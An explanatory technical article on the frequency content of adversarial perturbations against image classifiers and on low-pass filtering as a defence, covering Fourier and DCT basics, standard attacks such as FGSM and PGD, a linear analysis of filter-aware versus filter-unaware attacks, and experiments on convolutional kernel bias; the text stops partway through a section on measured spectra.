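# Frequency Content of Adversarial Perturbations and Low-Pass Filtering as a Defence

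## Frequencies, adversarial perturbations and low-pass filters

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In a standard example, an image classifier, which is a model that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, correctly labels a photograph of a panda. After a faint, carefully chosen pattern is added to the pixels, the classifier gives a different label, though a person sees no difference. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) named such inputs "adversarial examples" and showed that one altered picture often fools several networks, even when they have different numbers of layers or were trained on different images. The weakness has persisted through many generations of models. The main result of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is that small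 perturbations can fool most convolutional networks.

Low-pass filtering is among the simplest proposed defences. Images and sounds consist of slow variations (low frequencies) and rapid ones (high frequencies). Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, whereas adversarial perturbations often look like fine-grained noise. A low-pass filter therefore removes the high frequencies before the model receives the input, in the hope of removing the perturbation with them. The JPEG-compression defences of 2016 and 2017 relied on much the same reasoning.

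### Signals as sums of waves

A digital sound is a list of $N$ numbers, $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites the list as $N$ other numbers, one for each of a fixed set of waves:

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

The index $k$ is the frequency, the number of full cycles the wave completes over the length of the signal. Each $X_k$ is a complex number. Its size $|X_k|$ is the amplitude of the wave, its angle determines where the peaks fall, and $|X_k|^2$ is the power at that frequency. The spectrum of a signal is how its power is distributed across frequencies. The inverse transform adds the waves together and recovers the original signal exactly. Because the $x_n$ are real numbers, the coefficients at $k$ and $N-k$ are complex conjugates, so the highest frequency is $k = N/2$, where the wave changes sign from each sample to the next.

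For example, the discrete Fourier transform of the four-sample signal $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ has one non-zero coefficient, $X_0 = 4$. The signal $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ also has one, $X_2 = 4$, at the highest frequency that four samples can represent. For a greyscale image, $n$ and $k$ become pairs of numbers, one for each direction, and the waves become stripes that run across the image at various angles and spacings. For a colour image, the transform is usually applied to each channel separately.

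Parseval's theorem connects the two descriptions:

$$\sum_{n} |x_n|^2 = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k} |X_k|^2$$

The left side is the total energy of the signal, and the theorem shows that this total is the same whether one sums over samples or over frequencies. In the four-sample example, both sides equal 4. One can therefore measure how much of a perturbation's energy lies in each range of frequencies. If 70% of the energy is above some frequency, deleting everything above that frequency removes exactly that 70%. The largest change to any single pixel cannot be divided among frequencies this way, because it depends on how the peaks of the different waves line up.

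Many studies use a close relative, the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which builds the signal from cosines alone and so gives real coefficients. The common version, as Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, write it, is

$$g_k = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}$$

with $\lambda_0 = \sqrt{1/N}$ and $\lambda_k = \sqrt{2/N}$ otherwise. With this scaling the energy of the coefficients equals the energy of the signal without the factor $1/N$. JPEG compression cuts a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applies a DCT to each, which yields 64 coefficients per block. Maiya and colleagues number these from 0 to 63 and call 0 to 32 low and 33 to 63 high. Other authors draw the line elsewhere, so "high frequency" in one study need not match "high frequency" in the next.

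### The spectrum of a photograph

The low frequencies of a photograph are its broad variations in light and dark, such as a sky that brightens towards the horizon or the shading on a wall. Hair, grass, print and camera noise are mostly in the high frequencies, and a sharp edge contains both. Removing the high frequencies blurs the picture, while removing the low ones leaves something like a faint line drawing on grey. *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research*, a 2025 software paper, shows three natural scenes split in this way.

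Classifiers can use image content that people can barely see. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested models on severely filtered pictures from ImageNet, a large standard set of labelled photographs. The models still got more than 30% right when only the lowest frequencies were left and the pictures looked like blobs of colour. Accuracy reached 50% with only high frequencies left, even though those pictures were nearly invisible to a person. A filter that removes high frequencies therefore also removes information that classifiers can use.

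How the power falls off with frequency is one of the more dependable facts about natural images. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, photographed six scenes in England and Greece that contained no buildings or roads, digitised them and averaged their spectra over all orientations. Amplitude fell roughly as $1/f$, where $f$ is the frequency, and power therefore as $1/f^2$. White noise, by contrast, has a flat spectrum. Field offered a reason for the law: if a scene has the same relative contrast from near and from far, no scale is special, and $1/f^2$ is the power law that puts equal energy into every octave (a doubling of frequency). The calculation takes one line. In two dimensions the coefficients at frequency $f$ lie on a circle of length $2\pi f$, so the energy between $f$ and $2f$ is

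$$\int_f^{2f} \frac{c}{u^2} \, 2\pi u \, du = 2\pi c \ln 2,$$

which does not depend on $f$.

Six photographs are a small sample, and Field said that some scenes, such as a field of grass or the night sky, would break the rule. Larger samples mostly support the rule. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports an average across 12,000 patches from the van Hateren collection of natural photographs, with a slope close to −2 over more than a factor of ten in frequency. But the exponent varies with the pictures. Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, fitted the 96 × 96 pixel greyscale images of the STL10 dataset and found that power falls roughly as $1/f^3$.

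A rough calculation with these numbers shows why people try filtering. An image 256 pixels wide spans seven octaves, from 1 to 128 cycles per picture. Leaving aside the average brightness and the corners of the frequency plane, the top octave holds one seventh of the image's energy under an exact $1/f^2$ law and less than 1% under $1/f^3$. White noise has about three quarters of its energy in that octave, because three quarters of the coefficients are there. A filter that deletes the top octave would therefore remove most of the noise but little of the image.

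Because of this imbalance, "high frequency" in this literature usually means high relative to natural images. Yin and colleagues class Gaussian noise as high-frequency, even though its spectrum is flat, because natural images are concentrated at low frequencies. A perturbation can therefore count as "high-frequency" and still have plenty of energy at low frequencies.

### Budgets and attacks

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of a perturbation, since an unlimited one could replace the panda with a picture of a bus. An attacker may choose any perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, where the norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the perturbation's total energy, so by Parseval's theorem one can also compute it from the spectrum. Maiya and colleagues use typical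 $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet. Pixels in an ordinary image file take whole values from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each pixel to change by at most eight steps.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small steps can matter. Suppose the model multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and sums the results. If every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes only slightly. The paper's fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this idea to neural networks. It takes the gradient of the loss $L$ (a measure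 of how wrong the model's output is) with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in a single step in the direction that raises the loss: $\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.

FGSM is quick but fairly crude. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, moves back to the nearest point inside it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from many random points and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They proposed PGD as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone.

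The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. It minimises the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation plus a penalty that stops falling once some wrong class outscores the original one. It is much slower than FGSM.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, one (FAB) also uses gradients, and one (Square Attack) uses only the model's outputs on trial inputs. AutoAttack became the usual test of robustness. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench gave AutoAttack scores for more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically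 Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another. The attacker needs no access to the target, and the attack works because different models share many of their mistakes. The attacker can also band-limit any of these attacks by confining the perturbation to a chosen range of frequencies.

The main alternative to filtering is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked inputs and recomputes the attack as the model changes. Mądry and colleagues write it as $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$. For each input $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker chooses the perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ that maximises the loss $L$, and the developer chooses the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average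 of that loss.

### Filters and their scores

A low-pass filter keeps low frequencies and weakens or removes high ones. The most direct version has three steps: transform the image, multiply each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, and transform back. In symbols,

$$F(x) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M \odot \mathcal{F}(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $M$ is the mask of multipliers and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The frequencies that the filter lets through form its passband, and the cut-off is the frequency above which it removes or strongly weakens content. Masks come in several shapes; Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, kept a disc of coefficients around frequency zero. Filtering an input before it reaches the model is a form of purification, the general name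 for processing that aims to remove a perturbation.

The filter is linear, so $F(x + \delta) = F(x) + F(\delta)$. It can separate the image from the perturbation only by frequency. It therefore passes any part of $\delta$ below the cut-off to the model and removes any image content above it.

That loss lowers clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs that the model gets right. When Shaham and colleagues put their low-pass filter in front of Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, without retraining the classifier, clean accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points, from 95.6% to 85.5%.

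Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still gets right under attack. It is much harder to measure reliably, because it depends on the attack as well as on the model. If an attack fails to find an adversarial perturbation, there may be none within the budget, or the attack may have been too weak to find it. Croce and Hein found a clear case of a weak attack on a CIFAR-10 model whose output scores were so extreme that its computed gradients were zero for almost every pixel. PGD relies on those gradients, so it failed and the model looked robust. Dividing the scores by a constant changes none of the model's decisions, but it restored the gradients and lowered the measured robustness. Across more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

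The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. The same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 46% against their strongest attacks, which had full access to it, and 64% against transfer attacks. Robust accuracy therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing what information and access the attacker had, including whether the attacker knew about any filter in place.

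Shaham and colleagues distinguish three settings. A black-box attacker has neither the model's gradients nor knowledge of the filter, a grey-box attacker has the gradients but does not know about the filter, and a white-box attacker has both. Black-box and grey-box attacks in this sense are filter-unaware. The attacker computes the perturbation as if the filter did not exist, and may use much of the perturbation budget on frequencies that the filter removes. A filter-aware attack, which many papers call adaptive, accounts for the filter when optimising the perturbation, so it can concentrate the perturbation in the frequencies that the filter passes.

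The same attack can be filter-aware or filter-unaware, depending on how it is run. Running PGD on the bare model and filtering the results afterwards is a filter-unaware test, while running it on the filter and model together is a filter-aware one. The same is true of AutoAttack. Even Square Attack, which uses no gradients, takes the filter into account if the outputs it uses come from the filtered system.

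We still need to know whether adversarial perturbations and natural signals occupy different frequencies and, if they do, whether removing the frequencies where they differ stops an attacker. A yes to the first question does not imply a yes to the second, and researchers have disputed both. Maiya and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are not a high-frequency phenomenon in general and that their spectrum depends on the dataset. Yin and colleagues did find perturbations with relatively more high-frequency energy than natural images, at least for ordinarily trained models. They still expected filtering to fail, because those models also made mistakes under low-frequency noise, so an attacker who searched the low frequencies should find errors easily. Measured spectra can answer the first question, but testing the defence requires filter-aware attacks.

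## What theory predicts about a perturbation's spectrum and a filter's effect

Near a given input, a smooth classifier's loss is almost linear in the pixels, so the theory starts from a linear model with loss $L(x) = g \cdot x + c$, where the gradient $g$ has one entry per pixel and $c$ is a constant. We assume the model makes an error once the loss passes some threshold. A perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by $g \cdot \delta$, which we call the damage.

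### The spectrum of the best perturbation

Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $g \cdot \delta \le \|g\| \, \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \|g\|$, and the damage reaches this limit only when $\delta$ points along $g$. The best perturbation is therefore

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|},$$

and its spectrum is the spectrum of $g$, rescaled. The amplitude $|\hat g_k|$ (a hat marks the Fourier transform) measures how strongly the model responds to the wave of frequency $k$, so the perturbation has most energy where the model is most sensitive.

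The input $x$ does not appear in the formula. For example, if a model has $g = (1, -1, 1, -1)$ and the signal is the constant $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, all of the signal's energy is at frequency zero and all of the perturbation's is at the highest frequency. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography", in which a linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when other parts of the input are far larger. The data affect the perturbation only through training, which determines $g$. This is one way to understand Maiya and colleagues' claim that the spectrum depends on the dataset.

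Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the most damaging perturbation of a linear model's input is exactly the FGSM step, $\varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$, where $g$ is the gradient. Its damage is $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The step discards the magnitudes of the entries in $g$, but *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) notes that attackers still prefer signed gradients under $\ell_\infty$ budgets, while the raw gradient works well under $\ell_2$ budgets, where the Carlini–Wagner attack uses it.

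Taking the sign changes the spectrum. Suppose that $g$ is a single slow cosine wave. Its sign is a square wave, which has sharp jumps, and the Fourier series of a square wave is

$$\mathrm{sign}(\cos\theta) = \frac{4}{\pi}\left(\cos\theta - \frac{\cos 3\theta}{3} + \frac{\cos 5\theta}{5} - \cdots\right).$$

The original frequency keeps $8/\pi^2$, or 81%, of the energy. Another 9% moves to three times that frequency, and the remaining 10% moves to even higher frequencies.

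Real gradients look more like noise than like one wave. If $g$ behaves like Gaussian noise and two of its pixels have correlation $r$, their signs have correlation

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(r + \frac{r^3}{6} + \frac{3r^5}{40} + \cdots\right).$$

The spectrum is the Fourier transform of the correlation. The term in $r$ reproduces the original spectrum and carries $2/\pi$ of the energy, about 64%. The higher powers carry the other 36%, and their spectra are wider, since cubing the correlation convolves three copies of the spectrum. If a gradient has nothing above some frequency, the perturbation therefore extends to at least three times that frequency. Taking the sign flattens the spectrum, so it adds high frequencies only where they were scarce and leaves a white gradient white.

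Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, encountered this leakage when they tried to build band-limited attacks. At each step of PGD, they kept only a narrow frequency band of the gradient, then took the sign and clipped the result to the budget as usual. The resulting perturbations always had energy outside the band. Their alternative drops both operations and rescales the masked gradient to a fixed average size, which keeps the perturbation in its band but no longer enforces the strict $\ell_\infty$ limit. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) addresses the same problem by applying the frequency mask during the optimisation and again afterwards.

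The measured spectrum of an attack thus depends on the perturbation budget as well as the model. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case, limiting the perturbation's largest Fourier amplitude instead of its largest pixel change. Against a linear model, the best attack under this limit sets every Fourier coefficient to the maximum amplitude and copies only the phases of $g$. Its spectrum is flat regardless of how sensitive the model is to each frequency, as long as the model responds to all of them.

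### Adding the filter

An ideal low-pass filter $P$ in front of the model keeps every coefficient in the passband and deletes the rest. It is a projection, so applying it twice is the same as applying it once. The filter changes the damage to $g \cdot P\delta$, which equals $Pg \cdot \delta$ for any $\delta$. Under an $\ell_2$ budget there are three cases.

With no filter, the best attack does damage $\varepsilon\|g\|$, as before.

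A filter-unaware attacker still uses $\delta = \varepsilon g/\|g\|$, and the filter then removes part of it. The damage is

$$g \cdot P\left(\frac{\varepsilon g}{\|g\|}\right) = \varepsilon \, \frac{\|Pg\|^2}{\|g\|}.$$

A filter-aware attacker treats the filter and the model as one system, whose gradient is $Pg$. The best perturbation, $\varepsilon Pg/\|Pg\|$, lies entirely in the passband, so the filter removes none of it, and the damage is $\varepsilon\|Pg\|$.

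Let $\rho = \|Pg\|^2/\|g\|^2$ be the share of the gradient's energy in the passband. Relative to the undefended model, the damage is $\rho$ for the filter-unaware attack and $\sqrt{\rho}$ for the filter-aware one. Both attacks are weakened by a factor of $\sqrt{\rho}$ because the filtered model responds only to the passband. The unaware attack is weakened by the same factor again because it puts part of its perturbation outside the passband, where the filter removes it.

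Suppose the passband holds 13% of the gradient's energy, with $\|g\| = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, so that $\|Pg\|^2 = 13$ and $\|Pg\| \approx 3.6$. The damage is 10 without the filter. With it, the damage is 1.3 for the unaware attack (13% of the unfiltered damage) and 3.6 for the aware one (about 36%). On an input whose loss is 2 below the threshold, the unaware attack fails and the aware one succeeds. Both fail on an input whose loss is 5 below, so the filter helps somewhat even against an attacker who knows about it. To restore the damage to 10, the aware attacker needs 2.8 times the original budget and the unaware attacker needs 7.7 times.

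The gap between the two attacks widens as the filter removes more. If the passband holds only 1% of the gradient's energy, the unaware damage falls to 1% and the aware damage to 10%. A filter-unaware test therefore overstates a filter's protection most when the model's sensitivity is mostly above the cut-off, which is also when a low-pass filter looks most attractive.

If a model is equally sensitive to all frequencies, its gradient is white, and $\rho$ is the share of coefficients in the passband. A filter that keeps the lower half of the frequencies in each direction of an image removes three quarters of the coefficients, so $\rho = 1/4$ and the aware attacker retains $\sqrt{1/4}$, or half, of the original damage.

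Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the general version of this for attacks restricted to a chosen subspace, such as the passband. Their result depends on $\alpha$, the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace divided by its full length, which is $\sqrt{\rho}$ in the notation above. For a random subspace of dimension $k$ in a space of dimension $d$, $\alpha$ is close to $\sqrt{k/d}$. They cite an attack called SimBA that changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates of ImageNet pictures, out of roughly 150,000, and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time. The formula gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.1 for such an attack, which is evidently enough. If the gradient is exactly perpendicular to the subspace, no perturbation inside it changes a linear model's output. A low-pass filter would therefore be a complete defence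 only for a model with no sensitivity in the passband, and that model would not respond to anything the filter lets through.

The same percentages apply to $\ell_\infty$ budgets if the gradient behaves like Gaussian noise. The aware attacker's best perturbation is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(Pg)$, with damage $\varepsilon\|Pg\|_1$. The entries of $Pg$ are also Gaussian, with $\sqrt{0.13}$ times the spread, so the damage is again 36% of its unfiltered value. The unaware attacker uses $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. At a pixel where the full gradient is $g_i$, the filtered gradient has expected value $0.13\,g_i$, so the damage is 13%. Unlike in the $\ell_2$ case, the aware attacker's perturbation contains energy above the cut-off, because taking the sign introduces high frequencies. The filter removes that energy, but including it doesn't weaken the attack, since the budget limits only the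 largest pixel change. A filter-aware $\ell_\infty$ perturbation can therefore look fairly high-frequency even though all its effect comes from the passband.

### What the calculation leaves out

These figures are shares of damage and do not translate directly into accuracy, because whether a label changes depends on how far the loss was from the threshold. If an attack on the unfiltered model does ten times the damage needed to change the label, the label will still change after a filter cuts that damage to 36%.

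Real networks are also nonlinear. Filtering moves the input from $x$ to $Px$, where the network may have a different gradient, and the gradient keeps changing as the perturbation grows. Dohmatob and colleagues could extend the linear argument only to nonlinear two-class models whose gradient is reasonably large at most inputs and does not change too quickly between nearby ones. Their guarantee covers budgets up to $\alpha\beta/L$, where $\beta$ is the minimum size of the gradient and $L$ limits how fast it changes, and it guarantees only half the damage expected in the linear case. They tested such bounds by running FGSM in random subspaces, on small networks with synthetic data and on a convolutional network that separated handwritten 0s from 8s. The measured success rates were at or above the bounds in every case. This supports the linear argument for small models, but is weaker evidence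 for a deep network on photographs.

Retraining changes $g$ itself. A model trained on filtered images has to rely on frequencies inside the passband, so its sensitivity there grows and $\rho$ no longer describes the system. Zhang and colleagues trained a MobileNet, a small image classifier, from scratch on ImageNet pictures with all frequencies above a cut-off removed. With a cut-off radius of 25, in a spectrum that extends to a radius of about 159, the retrained model classified 66.5% of clean filtered pictures correctly, against 29.3% for an ordinary pretrained model on the same pictures. When PGD attacked the retrained model in the passband, its accuracy fell to 0.2%. The ordinary model, on unfiltered pictures, kept 5.0% accuracy under an attack on the same band. Retraining recovered most of the clean accuracy but apparently removed whatever protection the low sensitivity had provided.

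The calculation also ignores the useful signal that the filter removes. The filter changes the clean loss by $g \cdot (Px - x)$, which can push an input towards the threshold even without an attack. This is hard to avoid, because the directions that help an attacker are often the ones that the classifier needs. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) examined this with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. The experimenters confined the attack to various subspaces by projecting its gradients onto them. The attack found small perturbations only in subspaces containing directions that the network used for classification. In the same paper, shrinking the perturbed images and enlarging them again, which is a crude low-pass filter, removed part of the perturbations' effect.

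### Why convolutional networks respond to high frequencies

A filter helps in proportion to the share of the classifier's sensitivity that lies above the cut-off. This share is the most important quantity in the linear model, but the model does not explain why an image classifier is sensitive to those frequencies at all. One line of work looks for an explanation in the architecture.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter or kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. (These learned filters are part of the model, unlike the low-pass filter in front of it.) By the convolution theorem, sliding a kernel across a signal multiplies their Fourier transforms. A stack of such layers with no nonlinear steps between them is still a linear model, and the transform of its overall weights $\beta$ is the product of the transforms of the layers' weights,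 up to constants:

$$\hat\beta_k = \hat w_{1,k} \, \hat w_{2,k} \cdots \hat w_{L,k}.$$

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, asked which $\beta$ training selects. When there are more pixels than training examples, infinitely many linear classifiers usually fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent picks one of them without any instruction to prefer it, a tendency that researchers call implicit bias. For fully connected linear networks, in which each layer can be any matrix, the choice is the classifier with the smallest $\|\beta\|_2$ that separates the classes by a fixed margin, at every depth. For convolutional networks with $L$ layers, where the last layer is fully connected and each kernel is as wide as the signal, training instead tends towards a small value of

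$$\|\hat\beta\|_{2/L} = \Big(\sum_k |\hat\beta_k|^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2}.$$

The exponent arises because each coefficient is a product of $L$ factors, one from each layer. If $L$ factors multiply to $b$, the sum of their squares is smallest when each has size $|b|^{1/L}$, and it then equals $L|b|^{2/L}$. Training in effect keeps the sum of the layers' squared weights small, and a coefficient $\hat\beta_k$ adds $L|\hat\beta_k|^{2/L}$ to that sum. One coefficient of size 2 has the same energy as four coefficients of size 1, but with two layers it adds 4 to the sum while the four add 8. With four layers, the four add 2.8 times as much as the one. The bias therefore favours weights that use few frequencies, and it grows stronger with depth.

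The theorem applies only if the classes are linearly separable, the loss is exponential, and training drives the loss to zero and converges in direction. For more than two layers, it guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be the minimum. Most importantly, it does not determine which frequencies the model uses, since a model that uses two or three high frequencies satisfies it as well as one that uses two or three low ones.

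Faghri and colleagues derived a robustness result from the two-layer case. For a linear classifier, the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, measured in some norm, is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. This dual norm is the most that a perturbation of size one can change the classifier's output. The largest Fourier amplitude and the sum of the Fourier amplitudes are dual norms of each other. Since ordinary training makes the sum for $\hat\beta$ as small as the data allow, it also yields the linear classifier that best resists perturbations with a limited largest amplitude. This result implies little about robustness to $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ attacks, and Faghri and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish low frequencies from high ones.

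Deep networks respond differently to high- and low-frequency perturbations. When Faghri and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network under their Fourier budget, high-frequency perturbations succeeded with an amplitude limit of 8/255, but low-frequency ones failed until they raised the limit to 50/255. Sparsity alone cannot explain this difference.

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the missing factor is kernel size. Practical networks use kernels a few pixels wide, whereas the theorem assumes kernels as wide as the image. By the Fourier uncertainty principle, a function that is narrow in space cannot also be narrow in frequency. In one dimension, the frequency response of a kernel with $K$ weights is, apart from a phase, a polynomial of degree at most $K-1$, so it can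 be zero at no more than $K-1$ frequencies. A full-width kernel can therefore block everything except one wave, while a three-pixel kernel must pass all but at most two frequencies to some extent. Even an average of three neighbouring pixels, which is about as smooth as a kernel that small can be, passes a ninth of the power at the highest frequency.

This argument does not fully establish the paper's theorem, which states that narrower kernels concentrate more of the energy of $\hat\beta$ in high frequencies. For one kernel, the uncertainty principle gives a lower bound on the energy outside the low band. Narrowing the kernel raises this bound, but the energy need not change if it was already above the new bound. For several layers, the proof bounds the low band's share of the overall weights by the product of the layers' shares. That bound fails for single-pixel kernels. Each has a flat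 spectrum and so does their combination, so the low-frequency share stays the same as layers are added, while the product shrinks. The uncertainty principle also prevents a narrow kernel from being purely high-frequency. It therefore gives a reason to expect sensitivity spread across frequencies, which would look high-frequency next to the steep spectrum of natural images. Any stronger claim depends on the experiments.

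### Testing the explanation

Ortega Caro and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10: fully connected, full-width convolutional, local convolutional, and locally connected. A locally connected layer has small kernels like a local convolution, but learns a separate kernel for each position. They trained shallow and deep versions of each kind, with and without nonlinearities. They then attacked every network, mainly with $\ell_\infty$ PGD at 8/255, and averaged the spectra of the perturbations.

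The full-width networks behaved roughly as the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues predicts, including the nonlinear ones that it does not cover. For the deep linear versions, the Fourier amplitudes of the perturbations summed to 265 with full-width convolutions and 504 with fully connected layers. The total energies were much closer, so the full-width perturbations were concentrated in fewer frequencies. The local convolutional networks gave perturbations with much more high-frequency energy, and depth increased it. The locally connected networks showed this effect far less or not at all. To produce the full effect, a network must therefore both have small kernels and share them across positions, which makes the layer a convolution and ties it to frequencies.

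A separate test on greyscale CIFAR-10 varied the kernel width from 3 pixels to the full 32. As the kernels widened, the share of the weights' energy outside a fixed low-frequency band fell, and it fell more in networks with three hidden layers than in those with one.

The weights and perturbations matched less closely than linear theory suggests. If $\delta$ were proportional to $\beta$, their spectra would rank the frequencies identically, but the measured rank correlations were between 0.24 and 0.50. Ortega Caro and colleagues suggest that the match is loose because an attack needs only some of the available directions to change a label. The sign step in $\ell_\infty$ attacks probably also weakens the match.

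Their most direct test planted a signal in the data. For each of the ten classes they drew a random pattern, confined it to a ring of low, medium or high frequencies, and added it to the spectrum of every training and test image in that class. A network that notices the pattern can classify almost perfectly without looking at the picture. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, the journal version of the study, added accuracies without a planted signal for three of the architectures. The results for the deeper linear networks, in per cent, were:

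| Network | No signal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local convolution | 42.5 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
| Locally connected | 42.2 | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Full-width convolution | 40.1 | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Fully connected | 41 | 100.0 | 46.4 | 41.2 |

The fully connected and full-width networks can represent every linear classifier, including one that reads the planted pattern. They missed the medium- and high-frequency patterns because training did not lead them to such a classifier, which is good evidence of a bias in learning rather than a limit on capacity. Depth also mattered, since the shallow local network reached only 50.0% with the medium-frequency pattern and 53.6% with the high-frequency one. Comparing networks on the same pattern is more reliable than comparing results across patterns, because the experimenters made the low-frequency pattern 1,000 times stronger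 than the high-frequency one to allow for the spectrum of the images. Every network found the low-frequency pattern, so the table cannot show whether local convolutions prefer high frequencies to low ones, but it does show that they pick up medium- and high-frequency signals that the other networks miss.

A related experiment scattered the pattern over a random tenth of all frequencies. Nonlinear fully connected networks rose from 48.5% to 54.9%, full-width convolutional ones from 52.4% to 87.2%, and local convolutional ones from 56.7% to 97.8%. Scattering the pattern over a fifth of the frequencies instead lowered the full-width result to 79.5% and raised the fully connected result to 59.6%, as one would expect if only the convolutional networks are biased towards sparse spectra.

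A perturbation's spectrum also depends on the dataset, not only on the network's architecture. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between the spectra of the various networks, which they attribute to the lack of useful high-frequency information in the digits. Caro and colleagues found the pattern across architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), but not on MNIST or FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Local convolutional networks seem to use high frequencies readily mainly when those frequencies help with the task.

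The same architecture can also produce quite different perturbation spectra at different stages of training. In a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, perturbations computed early in training were mostly low-frequency and fairly large. As training went on, they shifted towards higher frequencies and became smaller. This fits an earlier finding that networks learn low-frequency features before high-frequency ones.

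If local convolutions make perturbations high-frequency, networks without them should have lower-frequency perturbations. Vision transformers use almost no convolution. They split the image into patches and relate the patches to one another through attention. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10 with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide and compared them with a ResNet-18 whose training they had stopped at a similar accuracy, about 80%. At every patch size, the transformers' perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies than the ResNet's, and larger patches shifted the energy to even lower frequencies. The transformers' first layer still resembles a convolution because it applies the same weights to every patch. Giving each patch its own weights shifted the energy lower in frequency again. Among pretrained ImageNet models, the researchers also found the highest frequencies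 in purely convolutional networks and lower ones in vision transformers, with hybrids in between. Those models differ in other ways too, so the controlled CIFAR-10 comparison is the stronger evidence.

The transformers were almost as vulnerable as the ResNet-18 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. PGD at 8/255 succeeded on at least 99.7% of test images for every transformer and on all of them for the ResNet-18. In the linear model, a vision transformer's lower-frequency gradient has a larger share $\rho$ in the passband, so a low-pass filter with the same cut-off should protect the transformer less than it protects a convolutional network.

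## Measured spectra of perturbations and of natural images

How much a low-pass filter can protect a classifier depends on which frequencies the classifier is sensitive to. In 2019, Yin and colleagues estimated that sensitivity in two ways. They attacked many images and averaged the spectra of the perturbations, and they also added one wave at a time to images and counted the classifier's errors.

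### Averaged spectra

Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every test image, subtracted the original from each attacked image and took the Fourier transform of the difference. They then averaged the amplitude at each frequency over the successful attacks. The average amplitude was about the same at every frequency for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier, but for an adversarially trained one it was highest at low frequencies, and the spectrum resembled that of natural images.

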